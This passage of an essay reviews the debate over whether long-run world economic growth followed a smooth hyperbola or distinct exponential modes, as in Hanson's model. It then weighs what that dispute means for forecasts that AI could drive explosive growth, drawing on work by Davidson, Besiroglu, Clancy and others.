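The economist Robin Hanson turned the idea of separate eras into a model that can be compared with data. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few exponential processes, each of which eventually overtakes the one before. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of these processes. The fastest one starts too small to notice but in time becomes the largest part of the economy and sets the overall growth rate.

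This version of Hanson's model needs four growth processes to fit the data well, and the fit is visibly worse with three. The extra process doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson had trouble saying what it represents, and thought it was there mainly to make the industrial transition more gradual. This supports Christiano's complaint about growth after 1500.

Hanson preferred a version with three modes and an adjustable transition between them. If x is the old mode and y the new one, their combined output is

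(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit gives these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | a for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

In Hanson's model, the switch to farming is sharp, which he explains by pointing out that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the switch to industry is much slower, and industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020. The leading formal model of separate eras therefore has growth speeding up gradually for centuries, much as Christiano said it did.

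The two versions of Hanson's model miss the data by 1.8% and 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But each version has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only three. The data are also weak. The population figures from 10,000 BC onward come largely from the same *Atlas* that Kremer used, and Hanson had only two population estimates from which to judge growth before then.

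Hanson also fitted the models to data up to 1900 and tested them on the 20th century. The four-process version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth. When fitted to all the data, his preferred version overestimated growth after 2000. When two modes contribute equally, its formula gives a growth rate halfway between theirs, which works out at about 5.5% a year in 2020, well above the growth of recent decades. As Christiano noted, recent slow growth is therefore a problem for this model as well as for the hyperbola.

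Roodman's main objection is that Hanson's model lacks a causal theory. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of farming and industry already existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to grow large enough to notice. The model makes growth depend on the date, but a theory should explain how the present state of the economy determines what happens next. Hanson did suggest a cause, though it isn't in the equations. A faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. If so, Hanson's view is closer to Kremer's than it looks, since size still drives the acceleration, but in a few large jumps.

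### Evidence for a mixture of the two

Roodman built his model partly to test whether these apparent jumps could be noise around a smooth trend. He fitted it to GWP from 10,000 BC to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than predicted, and the model gave about a one-in-ten chance of a result that extreme (a p-value of about 0.1). Roodman concluded that growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes. This was a fair concession to Garfinkel, but a one-in-ten result is only weak evidence against a smooth trend.

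Garfinkel says that a 2001 model by Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for ideas Kremer used, contains parts of both readings. In the model, more people produce more ideas, as in Kremer's theory, but growth also speeds up when institutions reward inventors better. According to Roodman, Jones went further than anyone else in matching such a model to history, using data on population and income per person going back to 25,000 BC.

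In the thread, the economic historian Anton Howes explained how steady progress might look like a sudden takeoff. The size of an industry limits how much an invention in it can affect total output. Even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Each invention also boosts growth only until everyone who can use it has adopted it. If these boosts are far apart, the economy seems to stagnate, but growth looks exponential when they come close together, as they have for the past two or three centuries.

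Ron Nielsen rejects the idea of a transition altogether. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), he argues that the growth rate of a hyperbola rises steadily, with no sudden acceleration, so it is a mistake to divide hyperbolic growth into separate regimes. This is true of a hyperbola, but whether history followed one is the question in dispute. Even some researchers who fit hyperbolas include a change of regime. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) describes population as growing exponentially some 10,000 years ago, at about 0.036% a year, and hyperbolically only later.

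Recent work on productivity suggests that growth rose in occasional steps. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, and economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grows by a roughly constant amount instead, so its percentage growth slows until something raises the amount. He dated these rare increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence of growth by constant amounts across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts follow the same pattern.

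Between those dates, productivity doesn't grow faster as it gets higher, contrary to what a hyperbola predicts. But the results don't fully support Garfinkel either, because the three steps are spread over almost three centuries and the first comes about a hundred years before the usual start date of the Industrial Revolution. The results also cover only productivity, and total output can accelerate for other reasons, such as faster population growth.

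## What the dispute means for forecasts of AI-driven growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than people might otherwise suppose. This matters most for forecasts that simply extrapolate a hyperbola, which lose nearly all their support if he is right. Forecasts based on what AI could do are weakened much less.

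### What the participants expected

Garfinkel told Roodman that if growth has risen in a few jumps, one natural way to forecast is to note that it has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and ask how likely at least one more jump is. He thought the probability should be above 50%, though lower than the hyperbolic model implies.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from few cases, gives a figure of this kind. It divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. Both earlier eras gave way to a faster one, so the estimated chance that the industrial era will do the same is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. But two cases are very little evidence, and the formula doesn't estimate when the change would happen. The foraging and farming eras each lasted thousands of years, so even if another jump is likely, it may not come this century.

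Growth could also slow down. Another commenter suggested that the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of an S-curve. If the number of transformative inventions is limited and people made most of them in the past 200 years, growth will fall back toward zero.

Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. But he didn't think that replacing the hyperbola with Hanson's series of growth modes makes a singularity less likely. In Hanson's preferred model, the doubling time fell about 250-fold from hunting to farming and about 140-fold from farming to industry. A similar fall would cut it from 6.3 years to between nine and 16 days. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, each is far shorter than the one before, so their lengths add up to a finite total, however many there are, and growth becomes infinite by a fixed date.

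Roodman uses the hyperbolic model mainly as a warning about extreme outcomes. The average of its forecasts for future output is infinite, and it stays infinite even if he gives the model a tiny weight and gives the rest to a conventional forecast of stagnation. The average doesn't help decide how much weight the model deserves, since it is the same for any weight above zero.

Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the history, and said this would not change even if Garfinkel persuaded him on every point. He still considered this important, because many people assume the future will be like the recent past. He thought further acceleration was the best single guess on either reading of history, but he mostly looked at what was happening in technology.

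He also described how AI might produce an apparent jump in growth. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. A year or two later, it adds about ten. Total growth would rise very quickly even though the automated part grew at a constant rate.

### Which arguments depend on the disputed history

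Two of Roodman's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson, discussed the essay in 2021. Karnofsky was writing a series arguing that the 21st century could be humanity's most important, because AI might greatly speed up science and growth, and he had cited Roodman's projection in support. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, he considered what would follow if better data decisively ruled out steady acceleration.

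Karnofsky would then replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic acceleration this century, though he admitted that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The theoretical case for AI-driven growth would remain, with somewhat less support from history. He also used history to argue that a claim that growth will break from a constant rate doesn't face an especially high burden of proof. That argument requires only that growth has changed greatly before, whether smoothly or in jumps. Karnofsky concluded that his claims would still look about right, which seems fair, because he used the record mostly to show that an explosion is possible.

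Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy is more systematic. It defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year and gives three separate arguments that AI could cause it.

| Argument | What it needs from history |
|---|---|
| More people once meant more ideas and faster growth, and AI systems could take the place of the extra people | Growth was already speeding up before industry, because population was growing |
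| Models of growth since 1900 often predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers | Modern data only |
| Nobody fully understands why growth rose, so nobody should rule out another rise | Growth is much faster now than in the distant past |

Only the argument about people and ideas depends on the history that Garfinkel disputes. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson acknowledged that most papers on long-run growth emphasise a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, and that such theories give less reason to think AI would speed up growth. He still believed the feedback between people and ideas was important, partly because of Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. His own check of the data suggested that growth had accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, and he listed Garfinkel's contrary finding as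 a question for further research.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, although an outline of the report's appendices still gives about 30%. He multiplied the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the chance that it then causes explosive growth (more than a third). His estimate of AI's arrival is a judgment about AI made in 2021, and does not come from economic history. By the same calculation, someone certain that such AI will arrive in time would put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third.

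The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely, and to him it matters little whether past growth rose smoothly or in a step. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so it might rise tenfold again. But this ratio depends heavily on the estimate of early growth. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would allow growth of 300% a year. In either case growth rose by about three percentage points, and nobody has ever seen a rise close to 30 points.

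Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way and would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it gives little idea of how likely such growth is. Garfinkel's doubts about the premodern data make the early growth rates, and therefore the ratio, even less certain.

### How AI could restart the feedback

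Kremer's feedback between people and ideas stopped working around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Davidson thinks this is the main reason growth stopped accelerating. AI that could do any job a person can do would restore the feedback, because firms could spend extra output on building more AI workers, which would also produce ideas.

Davidson's main criticism of Roodman's model is that it treats labour as something that extra output can buy, which hasn't been true for well over a century. It would become true again if AI could replace human workers. The model might then describe the growth that follows, but it can't predict when such AI will arrive.

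Davidson also objected that Roodman's model starts from growth of about 7% a year instead of the actual 3.5%. The starting point matters because hyperbolic growth accelerates slowly when the growth rate is low. In the simple equation with B = 0.55 and no shocks, growth takes about 20 years to reach 30% from 7%, but about 46 years from 3.5%. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median year in which explosive growth begins. Davidson's alternative, which starts from actual recent growth, delays that date by about 40 years.

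Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out when the new feedback would make growth accelerate. In the notation of Kremer's model, the condition is

β + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to more capital, including AI workers, when technology stays the same. It equals 1 if doubling capital doubles output. The second term measures how strongly technology eventually responds to more research spending. It is about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how much harder ideas are getting to find.

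If AI can do every job, a firm could double its output by copying a factory and the AI that runs it, so β should be about 1. The sum is then 1.32, and doubling both capital and research spending eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. That leaves even more to reinvest, so growth speeds up. Without such AI, the number of workers limits what extra machines can add. If β is then about 0.3, a typical figure for capital's share of output, the sum is only 0.62, and reinvestment can't keep growth going unless the population also grows.

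None of these numbers comes from premodern data. The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, but it doesn't require past growth to have been hyperbolic. Very fast growth may be possible even without increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth could pass 30% a year with no technological progress if an AI system that can replace a worker costs about $15,000 and the economy invests at least a fifth of its output.

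They cite Garfinkel's essay when acknowledging a reasonable debate about how well such models fit the distant past, but they find the basic argument persuasive even if the models describe history poorly. In 2023 they estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

The history still matters to their case. They count the acceleration of growth in Malthusian economies among the successes of their preferred growth theory, but if Garfinkel is right, that acceleration may never have happened. Modern data can't replace that evidence. As Davidson points out in his report for Open Philanthropy, output in the recent economy can't buy more people, so there haven't been increasing returns to the inputs it can buy. Without the premodern record, nobody has observed the feedback from output to inputs speeding up growth. The theory may still be right, but there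 would be much less evidence for it.

### What growth since 1870 suggests

The best historical evidence against explosive growth comes from the modern United States. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed daily life.

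Clancy used a simple model to explain why. Suppose that inventing technology requires many tasks, and that machines take over 1% of them each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which gain 1% more workers. But if ideas get harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more work every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. For growth to explode, automation must become much faster or cover every task.

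Besiroglu and Clancy debated whether AI able to do most or all human work would bring growth at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance, and Clancy 10% to 20%. Both accepted that growth had accelerated greatly in the past, though Clancy noted that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden increase in intelligence. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each replaced people in a narrow range of work, while advanced AI could take over many tasks at once. Because they disagreed about how automation would proceed, better estimates of ancient populations would do little to settle the question.

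Benjamin Jones explained why even very rapid progress in some parts of the economy may barely affect overall growth. As a product gets cheaper, it usually becomes a smaller part of the economy. Farming once made up about half of US output, but it became so productive that it now makes up only a couple of percent. The number of calculations a dollar can buy has grown by more than 30% a year, but growth in the economy as a whole has not accelerated. Spending shifts toward things that improve slowly, such as travelling across town or mending a broken limb. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

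Davidson answered that output could grow a great deal before it met such limits. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise 100-fold, which would take 18 years at a growth rate of about 30% a year. Such an increase wouldn't require products that nobody has yet imagined, but Davidson's comparison doesn't show that AI could supply enough housing, land or personal service for everyone to live that way.

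Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas Kremer used, has since made a similar case against rapid growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes his argument. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not nearly 100 million times as productive. In one illustrative calculation, total output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

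Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, came to think that slow-growing tasks matter less than this. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported simulations in which growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Even after they added obstacles such as investor uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, growth reached 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive near full automation.

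But the default version also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They concluded that people should be optimistic about growth but only moderately confident. The simulations use a model of AI and the economy, so their results and problems don't depend on premodern growth.

### How recent work uses the long-run record

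AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts range from an extra 0.1% of growth a year over the next decade to an extra 30%. Some recent work still uses the long-run record to support the high end. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Hanson's finding that long-run growth points to a possible explosion around the middle of this century, along with growth theory and surveys of AI researchers, to justify planning for accelerating progress. Garfinkel's criticism does little to weaken this argument, because a safety plan only needs such growth to be a realistic possibility.

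In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) are sceptical of fitting any single curve to the whole of history. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s, long before von Foerster's failed doomsday forecast, extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasts based on curves that level off have failed too. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. Their criticism therefore also applies to anyone who is confident that growth must slow down.

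Economists can also use the historical record to forecast slower growth. If productivity keeps rising by constant amounts, as in the model that Callum Jones and colleagues found useful for long-term forecasts, its percentage growth rate will keep falling. But the size of those increases has grown a few times since 1650, and AI might raise it again.

Even a perfect hyperbolic fit to the past would not establish that a singularity is coming. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Kremer's work as an example of a model that reaches infinity at a finite date. Such models assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but each round of a feedback loop takes time, whether AI is designing better AI or people are raising children. Ord proved that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any finite date, however much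 each round adds, though it can still be faster than exponential. By this argument, the human feedback that Kremer described could never have reached a singularity, because children take years to grow up. AI could make each round much shorter, but a singularity would require the time per round to shrink toward zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.
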